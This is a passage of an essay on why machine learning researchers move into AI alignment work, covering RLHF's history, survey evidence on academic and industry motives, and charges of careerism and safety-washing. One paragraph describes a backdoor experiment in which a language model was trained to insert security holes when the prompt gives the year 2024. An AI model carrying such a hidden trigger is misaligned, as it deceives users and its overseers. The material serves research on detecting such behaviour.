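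Curiosity alone may rarely cause a switch. In the blog post *Mech Interp Day 0*, an astronomer describes a strong interest in moving to mechanistic interpretability. But the astronomer also found astronomy fascinating, and thought that countless other subjects were equally interesting and that many of them mattered more to humanity. Because curiosity didn't favor one subject over the others, the astronomer based the decision on relevance and the insecurity of academic life. Most machine learning researchers are in a similar position, because they already have interesting problems. Curiosity may therefore influence which alignment topic they pick more than whether they leave their old field.

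### How text predictors became assistants

The case that alignment is useful starts with a weakness of early language models, which learned only to continue a text. Someone who typed "Write an apology to a customer whose parcel is late" might get three more writing exercises, because such a sentence often appears in a list of exercises on a web page. The model might have been able to write the apology, but its training had not rewarded it for doing what a user asked.

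Researchers who worried about future AI had been working on a remedy for years. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. He saw it as a first step towards aligning far more capable systems. At the time, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games.

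Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and engineers used the rankings to train the model that scores answers, called the reward model.
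3. Engineers adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores from the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts.

The second step turns people's choices into numbers. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give a prediction of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The match can't be perfect, since two contractors agreed only about 73 percent of the time. The third step lets the model improve on the examples it imitated in the first step, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

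The results gave companies a strong reason to care about alignment, whatever their managers believed about extinction. Evaluators preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, evaluators preferred the retrained one 85 percent of the time. The first and third steps together took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the language tasks of OpenAI's customers, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

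The method did not make the models reliable. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model gave several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it did so because its training data included few questions with false premises. The model also hedged too much, which they suspect happened because the contractors had rewarded humility.

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after this paper, and researchers elsewhere looked for simpler ways to train on preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about adapting language models to new languages, lists three such methods from 2023 and 2024. One of them, direct preference optimisation, doesn't need a separate reward model. Another only requires people to label each answer as good or bad, rather than rank several. Alignment had become an ordinary stage in building a chatbot, and machine learning researchers could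 contribute to it with skills they already had.

### Krueger's account of why the field grew

David Krueger, who had argued with Bengio about extinction as a student, thinks this usefulness brought other researchers in. In the third part of his memoir, published in 2026, he writes that he was always surprised by how few people in AI took up alignment purely out of curiosity, since it raises the kind of foundational problem that scientists usually love. He doesn't think fear of extinction brought them in either. In his account, interest surged from 2020, when models like GPT-3 could clearly do more than most users could get out of them and closing that gap became commercially valuable. He says people came to usually see alignment as a real technical problem but not an existential risk.

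Krueger had talked to other researchers about alignment for years, so he was well placed to notice this. But his account is best treated as an informed impression, because it relies on his memory of those conversations and he has said that he tries to write his daily blog posts in an hour or two at most.

Surveys and paper counts partly support him. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, support for more safety research rose sharply between 2016 and 2022, although the typical respondent did not become more afraid of an extremely bad outcome. Silva's counts fit less well with a surge starting in 2020, since most of the growth in safety papers came only in 2024. That delay is consistent with the idea that a successful product attracted people, but new grants and public warnings about extinction came in the same period. The papers' topics are more informative, because fear should have drawn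 many authors to subjects such as scheming and control, and few of the papers Silva counted address them.

Interpretability is harder to fit into Krueger's account. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that language researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar by 2016. Their first dedicated workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the association gave the subject its own conference track in 2020. The paper doesn't give attendance figures, but the dates show that many researchers wanted to understand language models before anyone could sell an assistant built on them, and years before extinction became a respectable subject.

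Krueger could reply that these people were studying language and had no interest in alignment. Most of them had not switched; they kept doing the same work while others began to call similar work alignment research. They are evidence that curiosity can sustain a popular research topic, but not that it leads people to change topics.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a second group, who joined later and called their work mechanistic interpretability. Many came from outside language research or even outside machine learning, often because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models could reduce it. This counts against Krueger's view that fear brought in few people. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe assigned authors to this group partly by whether they had entered through the alignment community, so it was bound to include many people worried about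 existential risk. Those who came from outside machine learning also don't count as machine learning researchers who switched.

This second group is a large part of the dedicated workforce. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering networks. That would be between a sixth and a third of the roughly 600 technical staff in the 80,000 Hours count, though the two estimates may not cover the same people. Reverse engineering has much less obvious commercial value than preference training, so usefulness is a poor explanation for why this group switched. Krueger's account better fits the much larger number of academics and students who added some safety work after ChatGPT.

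Krueger says that after the first surge, from 2021 and more so in 2022, professors who had been in AI as long as he had began telling him they were seriously worried about extinction and asking what they should do. If he is right, practical interest came before fear. Some researchers may have gone through both stages, starting with a method that improved their models and becoming alarmed as they learned how little it guaranteed.

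### Was the method as useful as it looked?

Christiano doubts that preference training made much commercial difference at first. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he wrote shortly after ChatGPT's release, he argues that imitating good examples works nearly as well. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, behaved like a conversational assistant, and showed the public several years of progress that few had noticed.

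A commenter disagreed and called preference training the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently launched without such training and behaved so badly that it seemed unsellable. Both sides were partly guessing, because OpenAI and Microsoft had not published full details. Others noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data between versions.

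This dispute matters less for Krueger's claim than it appears to, because a researcher choosing a topic in 2023 saw a hugely popular product and a published recipe that seemed to explain it. That was reason enough to work on preference training, even if a simpler method would have worked almost as well.

### Which problems they choose

A curious researcher may choose an elegant problem over an urgent one. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their toy results apply to real networks, and someone who loves the pentagon shapes in those results might never find out. Taste also affects people who are worried about AI. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano prefers to explain a tiny part of a network in great detail before worrying about larger ones, and admits this is "partly an aesthetic judgment". Neel Nanda, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that he had been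 won over by probes, a "really boring" technique that works.

A probe is a simple test for whether information can be read from a network's internal activity. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but in later work probes could detect almost perfectly whether it had been triggered. That would be enough for someone who only wanted to detect the behaviour, but someone who wanted to know how it works, or how to remove it, would have years of work left.

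Curiosity and concern can also lead researchers to the same problem. Olah thinks mechanistic interpretability's contribution to safety depends largely on solving superposition, because otherwise a dangerous concept that is rarely active could go unnoticed among the concepts it overlaps with. If he is right, a mathematician who studies superposition for its beauty is working on a problem that researchers worried about safety should want solved.

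Practical researchers are more likely to work on failures that customers notice. A company loses sales if its assistant ignores instructions, but it may lose nothing today if the assistant would deceive people in a situation nobody has tested. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Krueger worries about a "ditch of danger", in which alignment works well enough to make AI very useful but not to make it safe.

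### Whether they stay, and what they end up improving

Saphra and Wiegreffe predict that some researchers would stay in interpretability even if the alignment community lost faith in it, because they are curious about the tools they use. Many others might leave, and some funding might disappear. Nobody has yet tested this prediction by comparing how long people with different motives stay.

Even if the prediction is right, curious researchers would care more about a puzzle than about alignment. Someone who explained superposition might next ask why some networks learn faster than others, and the answer could help companies train stronger models. They might also lose interest if AI systems started solving the puzzles before them, as Tsimerman fears will happen in mathematics. Researchers who came because alignment is useful have a reason to stay while products misbehave, but little reason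 to continue once the products are good enough to sell.

The worry about drifting into capabilities work applies to interpretability as well as to preference training. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the alignment community opposed publishing interpretability results because they might advance dangerous capabilities. For preference training, Christiano's wild guess is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language model training, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His critic in the discussion thought the effect was much larger and that ChatGPT had led to the equivalent of about $10 billion in extra AI investment, mostly because of preference training. Christiano was judging his own work, and his critic had long argued that it was harmful.

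Christiano's main defence is that researchers cannot make much progress on harder problems until they have built the basic solution and seen how it fails. For example, they need to be able to train models on people's scores before they can study how a model learns to mislead the people scoring it. This defence works equally well if the method's builder only wanted a better chatbot.

Others similarly defend curiosity on the grounds that a correct explanation of how a network stores concepts can help anyone, including people who want to detect deception. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should try to understand networks fully, even though less ambitious methods produce useful results sooner, partly because full understanding makes it much easier to work out what a network is really doing.

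But Barez and colleagues warn that the assumed link between understanding a model and making it safer is largely untested. A researcher's motive may not change the value of a result, but it will affect which results they look for. Funders can partly correct for this, for instance by paying for new interpretability methods on condition that researchers test them against a simple probe on models with planted deceptive behaviour. Curious researchers who accepted the money would have to find out whether an elegant explanation also helps to detect a dangerous model.

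## Do academics and industry researchers have different motives?

If academics and industry researchers behave differently, the cause may be what their jobs let them do rather than what they want. A professor who becomes curious about superposition can read about it tomorrow and assign a student to it next term. An engineer who trains new models for a company usually needs the agreement of a manager, who will ask what the company gains. Even if the two are equally curious, the professor is more likely to switch.

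### How the two jobs differ

The last column of the table gives a prediction based on each difference.

| | Universities | Companies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Researchers mostly choose, within what grants will pay for | Managers mostly choose | Curiosity matters more in universities, usefulness in companies |
| Publishing | Careers depend on it | Employers may limit it | Academics wait until good conferences welcome alignment papers |
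| Computing power and unreleased models | Little of the first and almost none of the second | Frontier labs have both | Capability jumps affect lab staff earlier |
| Pay and shares | Lower pay and no shares | Higher pay, often with shares | Money can attract academics to a lab, but staff who leave a lab need another motive |
| Confidentiality | Few limits on discussing work | Staff keep much of their work secret | Academics are influenced by a wider circle, lab staff mainly by colleagues |
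| Job security | Strong with tenure, weak without it | A company can close a team | Tenured professors can act on unpopular fears more safely |

Academics have less freedom than the first row suggests. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, compared more than 5,000 US scientists with doctorates in the life and physical sciences. Seventy percent of those in universities mainly did basic research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake, compared with 6 percent of those in companies. Seventy-eight percent of the academics were very satisfied with their independence, as were 51 percent of the industrial scientists. Funders often judge applicants by their record in a subject, which makes it harder for academics to change direction. About a quarter of the academics were also outside the tenure system, and many of these probably worked on other people's projects. Academics in that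 position may find it harder to try alignment than engineers whose companies allow time for personal projects.

Lab staff can see what a new model does before the public can, so if capability jumps prompt researchers to switch to alignment work, those in labs should start switching before a release and those in universities after it. Bengio fits the prediction for universities, since he changed his mind only once ChatGPT and GPT-4 were public. The prediction for labs is hard to check because they seldom announce internal transfers.

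A shortage of computing power can also give academics a reason to switch that is unrelated to AI risk. A professor who can't afford to train a competitive language model gives up little by switching, and may find that studying how a small model works internally is one of the few ways left to do original work on language models.

Confidentiality could give industry researchers a motive that academics lack. If a lab lets its alignment team publish but keeps its training methods secret, an engineer who misses writing papers has a reason to join that team, whereas an academic can publish on either topic. Engineers who make models more capable also have a more direct reason for unease than most academics do, although Bengio felt uneasy about decades of university research.

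### Would scientists take less pay for more freedom?

Economists have tried to measure how much scientists value working as academics do. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, explains a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which professors choose their own approach to a problem and companies choose for their staff. A company then has to pay

R + (1 − α) × z.

R is the wage a scientist would accept if they were free to choose their own approach. α is the chance that they would have chosen the company's approach anyway, and z is the extra pay that makes up for following an approach they dislike.

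Suppose engineers would accept $150,000 to do work they chose freely, and would need $60,000 more to do work they would never choose. An engineer who would choose 90 percent of the assigned work needs an extra $6,000. One who would rather study alignment, and would choose only 20 percent of the assigned work, needs an extra $48,000. If the second engineer moves to the company's alignment team and would choose 90 percent of the work there, the company could keep that person for $42,000 less. A company might therefore allow the switch to keep a good employee, even if its managers saw little value in alignment.

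The model assumes that scientists will give up pay for this freedom. The evidence came from a 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern, who surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post at leading universities and medical centres. He asked about the salary in each job offer, and whether the employer would let them publish, reward them for publishing, and let them continue their existing research. The main analysis covered 164 offers to 66 people who each had more than one.

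Having several offers per person matters because the best candidates can get both high pay and freedom. These invented salaries show the problem:

| | Job without publishing | Job with publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Excellent candidate | $150,000 | $120,000 |

If the average candidate takes the job without publishing and the excellent candidate takes the job with publishing, an economist who sees only those two salaries will think that publishing jobs pay $20,000 more. Comparing the offers each person received shows that publishing jobs pay 20 percent less.

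Stern found a similar reversal. When he compared offers without accounting for who received them, jobs that favoured science seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could easily have been chance. Among offers to the same person, those jobs paid about 20 percent less. The result was similar when he left out university jobs, so it does not simply reflect low academic salaries.

A biologist may accept lower pay to publish because papers will help them get their next job. Williams notes that Stern's results cannot rule this out. The same doubt applies to an engineer who takes a pay cut to join an alignment team that publishes. The engineer may care about the work, or may be building a reputation that will lead to a better offer later.

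Later studies found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. Some seemed to consider publishing a burden. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied over 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly wanted more money to give up publishing. They also wanted higher salaries even when they could publish, so a company that allows publishing should not expect to hire the best people cheaply.

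Academia and industry also attract different people from the start. Roach and Sauermann (*A taste for science?*, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had less taste for academic science, and cared more about salary and access to resources, than those who preferred universities. If machine learning students are similar, academics should more often move into alignment out of curiosity, and industry researchers for pay or access to powerful models.

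Academics and industrial scientists overlap a great deal in what they want from a job, so the sector someone works in is a poor guide to their motives. In Sauermann and Stephan's survey, 81 percent of academics and 61 percent of industrial scientists called independence very important in a job. If we picked one person from each sector at random, they would agree on whether independence is very important 57 percent of the time. In another 12 percent of cases, only the industrial scientist would call it very important.

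Some of the gap may also come from what people feel able to admit. Sauermann and Stephan suggest that academics may feel expected to value independence, while industrial scientists may find it easier to say they care about money. An academic who moves to a lab's alignment team for the salary could be less willing to say so than a colleague from another company.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to machine learning. Even within industry, 71 percent of the life scientists in Sauermann and Stephan's survey had published in the previous five years, compared with 54 percent of the physical scientists. The economists asked about pay, publishing and independence, so their results can't show whether fear of a catastrophe would affect the two sectors differently.

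### Field's results by occupation

Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, covers that fear more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded. Most of the people contacted had written machine learning papers for the NeurIPS conference, and the others were doctoral students or Field's professional contacts. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, which also funded the study.

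The table gives average agreement before the reading experiment, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
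| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Field gives the size of each group only as a percentage, but the averages show how few people were in each. Everyone answered in whole numbers, so an average of 3.57 could come from 14 people whose answers add up to 50. All the industry averages fit a group of 14, those for safety researchers fit a group of seven, and those for academics fit a group of 55.

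With only 14 industry respondents, the difference between 3.27 and 3.57 means little. If the two sectors held identical views, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 40 percent of the time. If two of the 14 had each answered two points lower, the gap would almost have disappeared. The gap between academics and safety researchers is far too large to be due to chance, but people who join a safety fellowship have probably already decided that the risks are serious.

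The industry answers are also mixed. Industry researchers were more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but less inclined to think AGI was too far away to worry about. They rejected the idea that safety work wastes time even more strongly than safety researchers did. Perhaps they value safety because customers want reliable products, which would fit the prediction that usefulness matters more in companies. But chance could easily explain these differences too.

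### Why other surveys point elsewhere

Earlier evidence differs. The 2022 figures that Grace and colleagues compared with other years come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), for which AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. A later analysis compared respondents in universities with those in industry.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that industry researchers were significantly more concerned than academics that people would be unable to control AI, but that academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk. Gates concluded from the same charts that industry researchers were more worried about both a loss of control and an extremely bad outcome in general. The survey asked separately about extremely bad outcomes and about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the two accounts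 may differ because they refer to different questions.

In Gates's interviews, academics and industry researchers were similarly sympathetic to the risk arguments. Industry researchers tended to expect AGI slightly sooner, while academics were somewhat more interested in doing alignment research. Many interviewees never answered the question about interest, so a few people's answers could account for that difference.

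Part of the conflict may come from Field putting safety researchers in a separate group, whereas the 2022 comparison was only between academia and industry. A worried researcher on a company's safety team could therefore count as industry in 2022 but not in Field's results. If three people who gave the safety researchers' average answer were added to Field's 14 industry respondents, the industry average would fall from 3.57 to 3.22, slightly below the academics' 3.27.

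The two surveys also asked different questions. The 2022 analysis counted people who gave a bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, whereas Field asked whether catastrophic risks were "generally overstated". An engineer who puts the risk at 10 percent but hears colleagues talk as though it were 50 percent could count as worried in the first survey and sceptical in the second. If people in industry hear more extreme claims, they could be more worried than academics and still more likely to call the risks overstated.

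Differences in who responds could make a survey show a gap between the sectors where none exists. Suppose 20 percent of researchers in each sector are worried. Suppose also that worried academics respond as often as other academics, but worried industry researchers respond twice as often as their colleagues, perhaps because they can't discuss the subject freely at work. The survey would then find that 33 percent of industry researchers were worried, compared with 20 percent of academics. This happens when worry affects the decision to respond more in one sector than in the other, and a low response rate in one sector would not cause it by itself.

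Opinions may also have changed between the AI Impacts survey, which finished before ChatGPT came out, and Field's, which came afterwards. Field, Douglas and Krueger held interviews in 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at frontier labs were. That fits the prediction that people who see new models early expect faster change, but only 25 people took part. The University College London survey is large enough to compare the two groups properly, but its best-known result, that few researchers put existential risks first, combines all respondents.

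These surveys therefore give little reason to think fear is much stronger in one sector than the other. However, they cover researchers in general, and the few who switch may differ from their colleagues.

### What switchers in each sector say

No published study appears to have compared the stated motives of academics and industry researchers who switched into alignment. Individual accounts might suggest that academics act from conviction and industry researchers look for better work. Bengio, a professor, wrote about a danger that might be only years away and the harm his life's work might do. Schulman, who moved between companies, mentioned hands-on research and colleagues with the same interests.

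Other accounts don't fit a clear split between academic and industry motives. Olah works at a company, but his main emotional reason for studying neural networks is their beauty, which sounds more like an academic's answer. Coxon and Zarkesh also worked in industry and gave moral reasons for leaving, though neither moved into alignment. Hobbhahn, a doctoral student, worried about money and a stable career before his grant arrived.

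The sector also affects what people can say in public. Someone who leaves one AI company for another may have to keep the first company's plans secret, and has good reason to stay polite about former colleagues. A tenured professor explaining a change of mind has fewer constraints. Schulman's statement does not mention new systems or timelines, but he may have left out some of his worries, so the omission is weak evidence that they did not matter to him.

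The 2021 survey by the nonprofit AI Safety Support offers some evidence on practical needs. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas, while people in industry more often wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. People in industry also cared more about how a step would look to employers. They were more concerned about funding too, which the analysis calls surprising.

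The result about funding makes sense if respondents were thinking about their own income. An academic who already has a salary or stipend can begin a small alignment project without losing it, while an engineer may have to resign first. The answers therefore show what each group still needed in order to start safety work, but little about why either wanted to do it. Some questions had only about 30 academic respondents. A former employee of the nonprofit estimates that half of all respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so many may not have been established researchers.

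### Separating motive from opportunity

Gates concluded from interviews that interest in alignment research mostly reflected whether people had room for a related project. If so, academics could show more interest than industry researchers without being more worried, because they usually have more freedom to choose what they work on.

Differences in opportunity can make two groups with the same motives appear to have different ones. Suppose the expected benefit of switching (p × H × r in the earlier formula) is spread evenly across researchers in each sector, from 0 to 10 years' worth of their present work. An academic who switches gives up the equivalent of four years' work, and an industry researcher gives up eight because they would lose pay and shares.

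| | Academics | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected benefit, everyone | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| Share who switch | 60% | 20% |
| Average expected benefit, switchers only | 7 | 9 |

Academics and industry researchers began with the same views on alignment. Industry researchers had to give up more to switch, so fewer of them did, and those who did were the most convinced. Counting the moves therefore makes academics seem to care more about alignment, while interviewing only the switchers makes industry researchers seem to care more.

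Switching could also be harder for academics than for industry researchers. An engineer who transfers to an alignment team at the same lab may keep the same salary, shares and computers, while a professor has to find new grants and learn a new literature. The professors who switch would then seem more convinced. Comparisons of motives therefore need to separate internal transfers from moves to a nonprofit or a university.

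Economists could adapt Sauermann and Roach's method to hold opportunity constant. They would describe two hypothetical jobs, one on alignment and one on making models more capable, with the same employer, colleagues, computing power and publishing rules. Academic and industry researchers would then state the lowest salary they would accept for each. Someone who wants $200,000 a year for the capabilities job and $170,000 for the alignment job would give up $30,000 a year to work on alignment. If researchers in both sectors would give up the same amount on average, unequal rates of switching would probably come from unequal opportunities.

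Real job offers would be better evidence than surveys, because people who say they would take a lower salary to work on alignment don't have to follow through. Some candidates probably receive offers from both an alignment team and a capabilities team, as Stern's biologists did from different employers. If labs recorded both salaries, the candidate's previous employer and the final choice, economists could compare how much pay people from universities and companies gave up to work on alignment.

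## How much of the movement is careerism or relabelling?

Critics who call much of AI safety fake may be doubting the researcher's motive, the novelty of the work or its effect, and evidence about one can be irrelevant to the others. For example, a researcher who gives up pay to work on alignment probably cares about the subject, but the pay cut doesn't show that the work is new or that it makes any AI system safer.

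| Charge | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A researcher continues the same work under a new name | Delete the safety vocabulary from the new papers. Do the questions, methods and experiments still differ from the old ones? |
| Careerism | A researcher takes up new work for status or pay | Would the researcher still choose alignment if another topic offered the same rewards? |
| Safety-washing | Work or claims make a company look safer than it is | Did the risk fall by as much as the company implies, beyond what a more capable model would have brought anyway? |

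A statistician might spend ten years studying whether image classifiers give low confidence scores when they are likely to be wrong, then start calling this AI safety because conference reviewers have begun to welcome the term. She has relabelled her work, but if it helps engineers catch failing models, it isn't safety-washing. An engineer who joins an alignment team for the salary and then invents a good way to detect deception is a careerist whose work is new and useful. A professor who fears extinction might take a pay cut to join a lab and publish an honest study of one narrow danger. If the lab's marketing staff then cite the study as proof that the whole model is safe, the lab is guilty of safety-washing, though the professor has done nothing wrong.

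Relabelling matters more than careerism when counting switches, because a careerist may have switched completely, whereas someone who only renames their work hasn't switched.

### A method that serves both purposes

Alignment work is hard to separate from commercial work because the same work can serve both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, an engineer who fears losing control of AI and one who wants a better product would collect the same comparisons and run the same code. If a funder refused to support anything that makes models more useful, it would exclude this method and much of the research into how it fails, but funding anything that makes models more obedient would subsidise ordinary product development.

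Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that John Schulman argued in 2021 that WebGPT counted as alignment. The project aimed to let language models browse the internet, and Schulman argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. ChatGPT, which a researcher from the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", inherited much from the project.

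Without the argument about honesty, WebGPT would look like ordinary product research. But anyone who joined because of that argument was not a careerist, and an assistant that checks its facts may well mislead people less often. The argument was controversial at the time. A commenter on Ngo's essay, who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, remembers telling everyone involved that it was obviously a poor reason for the project.

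### What the 2024 benchmark study measured

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply by being more capable. These benchmarks are standard tests of properties such as honesty and fairness.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then calculated the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This capability score captured about 71 percent of the variation.
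2. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, arranging the results so that a higher number always meant safer.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The correlation ranges from −100 percent for opposite rankings to 100 percent for identical ones. If four models ranked the same on safety as on capability, except that second and third place were swapped, the correlation would be 80 percent. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 percent low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

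| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| It resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
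| It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score on TruthfulQA as progress on safety. The larger model would probably also flatter users more and be able to answer more questions about weapons, so the company could make a more dangerous model look safer by choosing which results to publish.

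The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. Part of that score is the calibration error, and the rest is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the model's answer is right. Suppose one model assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time, while another assigns 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. Using the Brier score to compare their calibration would reward the second model for its accuracy.

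Ren and colleagues suggest that safety-washing has three sources: people assume that work by well-known safety researchers must be safety research, companies want good publicity, and applicants describe capabilities work as safety to appeal to funders. The paper doesn't estimate how common each one is, and its figure of around half refers to benchmarks, not researchers. It leaves out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, although interpretability is one of the three topics that dominate Silva's count of safety papers.

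A high correlation across models doesn't show that a particular project achieved nothing. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, made evaluators like GPT-3's answers much more without making the model larger. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can avoid the problem by comparing safety methods on a single model, but they observe that later researchers tend to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

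Their figures describe the models of 2024, and they advised researchers to check the correlations again as training methods changed. When one of them cited the study two years later in the discussion of Ngo's essay, a reader asked for data on newer models, and nobody there supplied any. The writer nostalgebraist also raised an early objection to the method in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a blog post about the study, pointing out that the methods section never explained what the paper meant by a benchmark's "slope".

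*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) gives a more recent impression, though not a new measurement. It describes more capable models as also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This could be because greater capability brings some alignment with it, or because the companies with the strongest models also do the most alignment training, so the correlation by itself doesn't show how much credit alignment researchers deserve.

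### Ngo's charge of self-deception

The companies and applicants whom Ren and colleagues describe may know that they are exaggerating. Ngo is more concerned with people who deceive themselves. He argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade while believing, or telling themselves, that they were making AI safer.

Many of these researchers judged a project by asking whether the world would be slightly safer with it than without it. To answer, they had to guess what companies and governments would otherwise have done. Many guesses are plausible and nobody can check them, so a researcher attracted to a prestigious project can usually find one in which the project helps. Ngo thinks their colleagues rarely challenged such reasoning, because they were afraid to criticise powerful people and preferred to treat disagreements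 as honest mistakes.

Ngo gives the example of "overhang" arguments that faster progress now would avoid a sudden jump later. If companies reached a dangerous level of AI in 2030 instead of 2035, they would have fewer chips, so getting through the dangerous stage might take three years instead of one, giving everyone more time to react. Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other shortage would still slow things down, when speeding up everything would leave no shortage. One commenter replied that the argument was only ever about slower progress through the dangerous stage, which a smaller stock of chips would still provide.

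Ngo also notes that some people at DeepMind defended language models as a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Yet alignment researchers at all three companies built language models and then trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the safety argument was insincere. The evidence is weaker if the people who made the argument weren't the ones who later decided to use reinforcement learning, or if they thought that adding a little of it to a language model was much less dangerous than training an AI entirely that way.

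Ngo's account of himself is more convincing. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While there, he accepted chief executive Sam Altman's overhang argument that faster progress in algorithms would make a later jump less likely. He fully stopped believing that this was Altman's real motive only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make the jump larger. He now thinks he had been avoiding the possibility that Altman was not giving his real reasons. If so, Ngo would have given a sincere but incomplete answer if an interviewer had asked about his own motives at the time.

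Most of the people in the essay already cared about alignment when they did the criticised work, so the essay is better evidence that sincere researchers can drift into capabilities work than that people switch into alignment for selfish reasons.

### Replies to Ngo

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agrees that incentives distort people's beliefs, and thinks that intelligent people just produce cleverer justifications. But he doubts that most people can keep making sacrifices for integrity. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to work through a problem, and decided not to pursue them. Groups get no credit for work they choose not to do, and his has had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. He would prefer to change what the field rewards. Another commenter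 said he could probably earn ten times his income in a capabilities job but would rather not die. If he is right about the salary, careerism is a poor explanation for his choice.

Sam Marks leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise very capable AI. He says he would have made many of the same choices as Paul Christiano, whose work on human feedback Ngo criticises, and that he would reconsider his own career if someone showed that those choices had made things worse. But he thinks Ngo has described the harms without properly examining the benefits. Current models could cause havoc but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Marks thinks alignment researchers may deserve some credit for this. He also argues that studying alignment inevitably raises questions about capabilities, and that researchers who avoid those questions do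 worse science.

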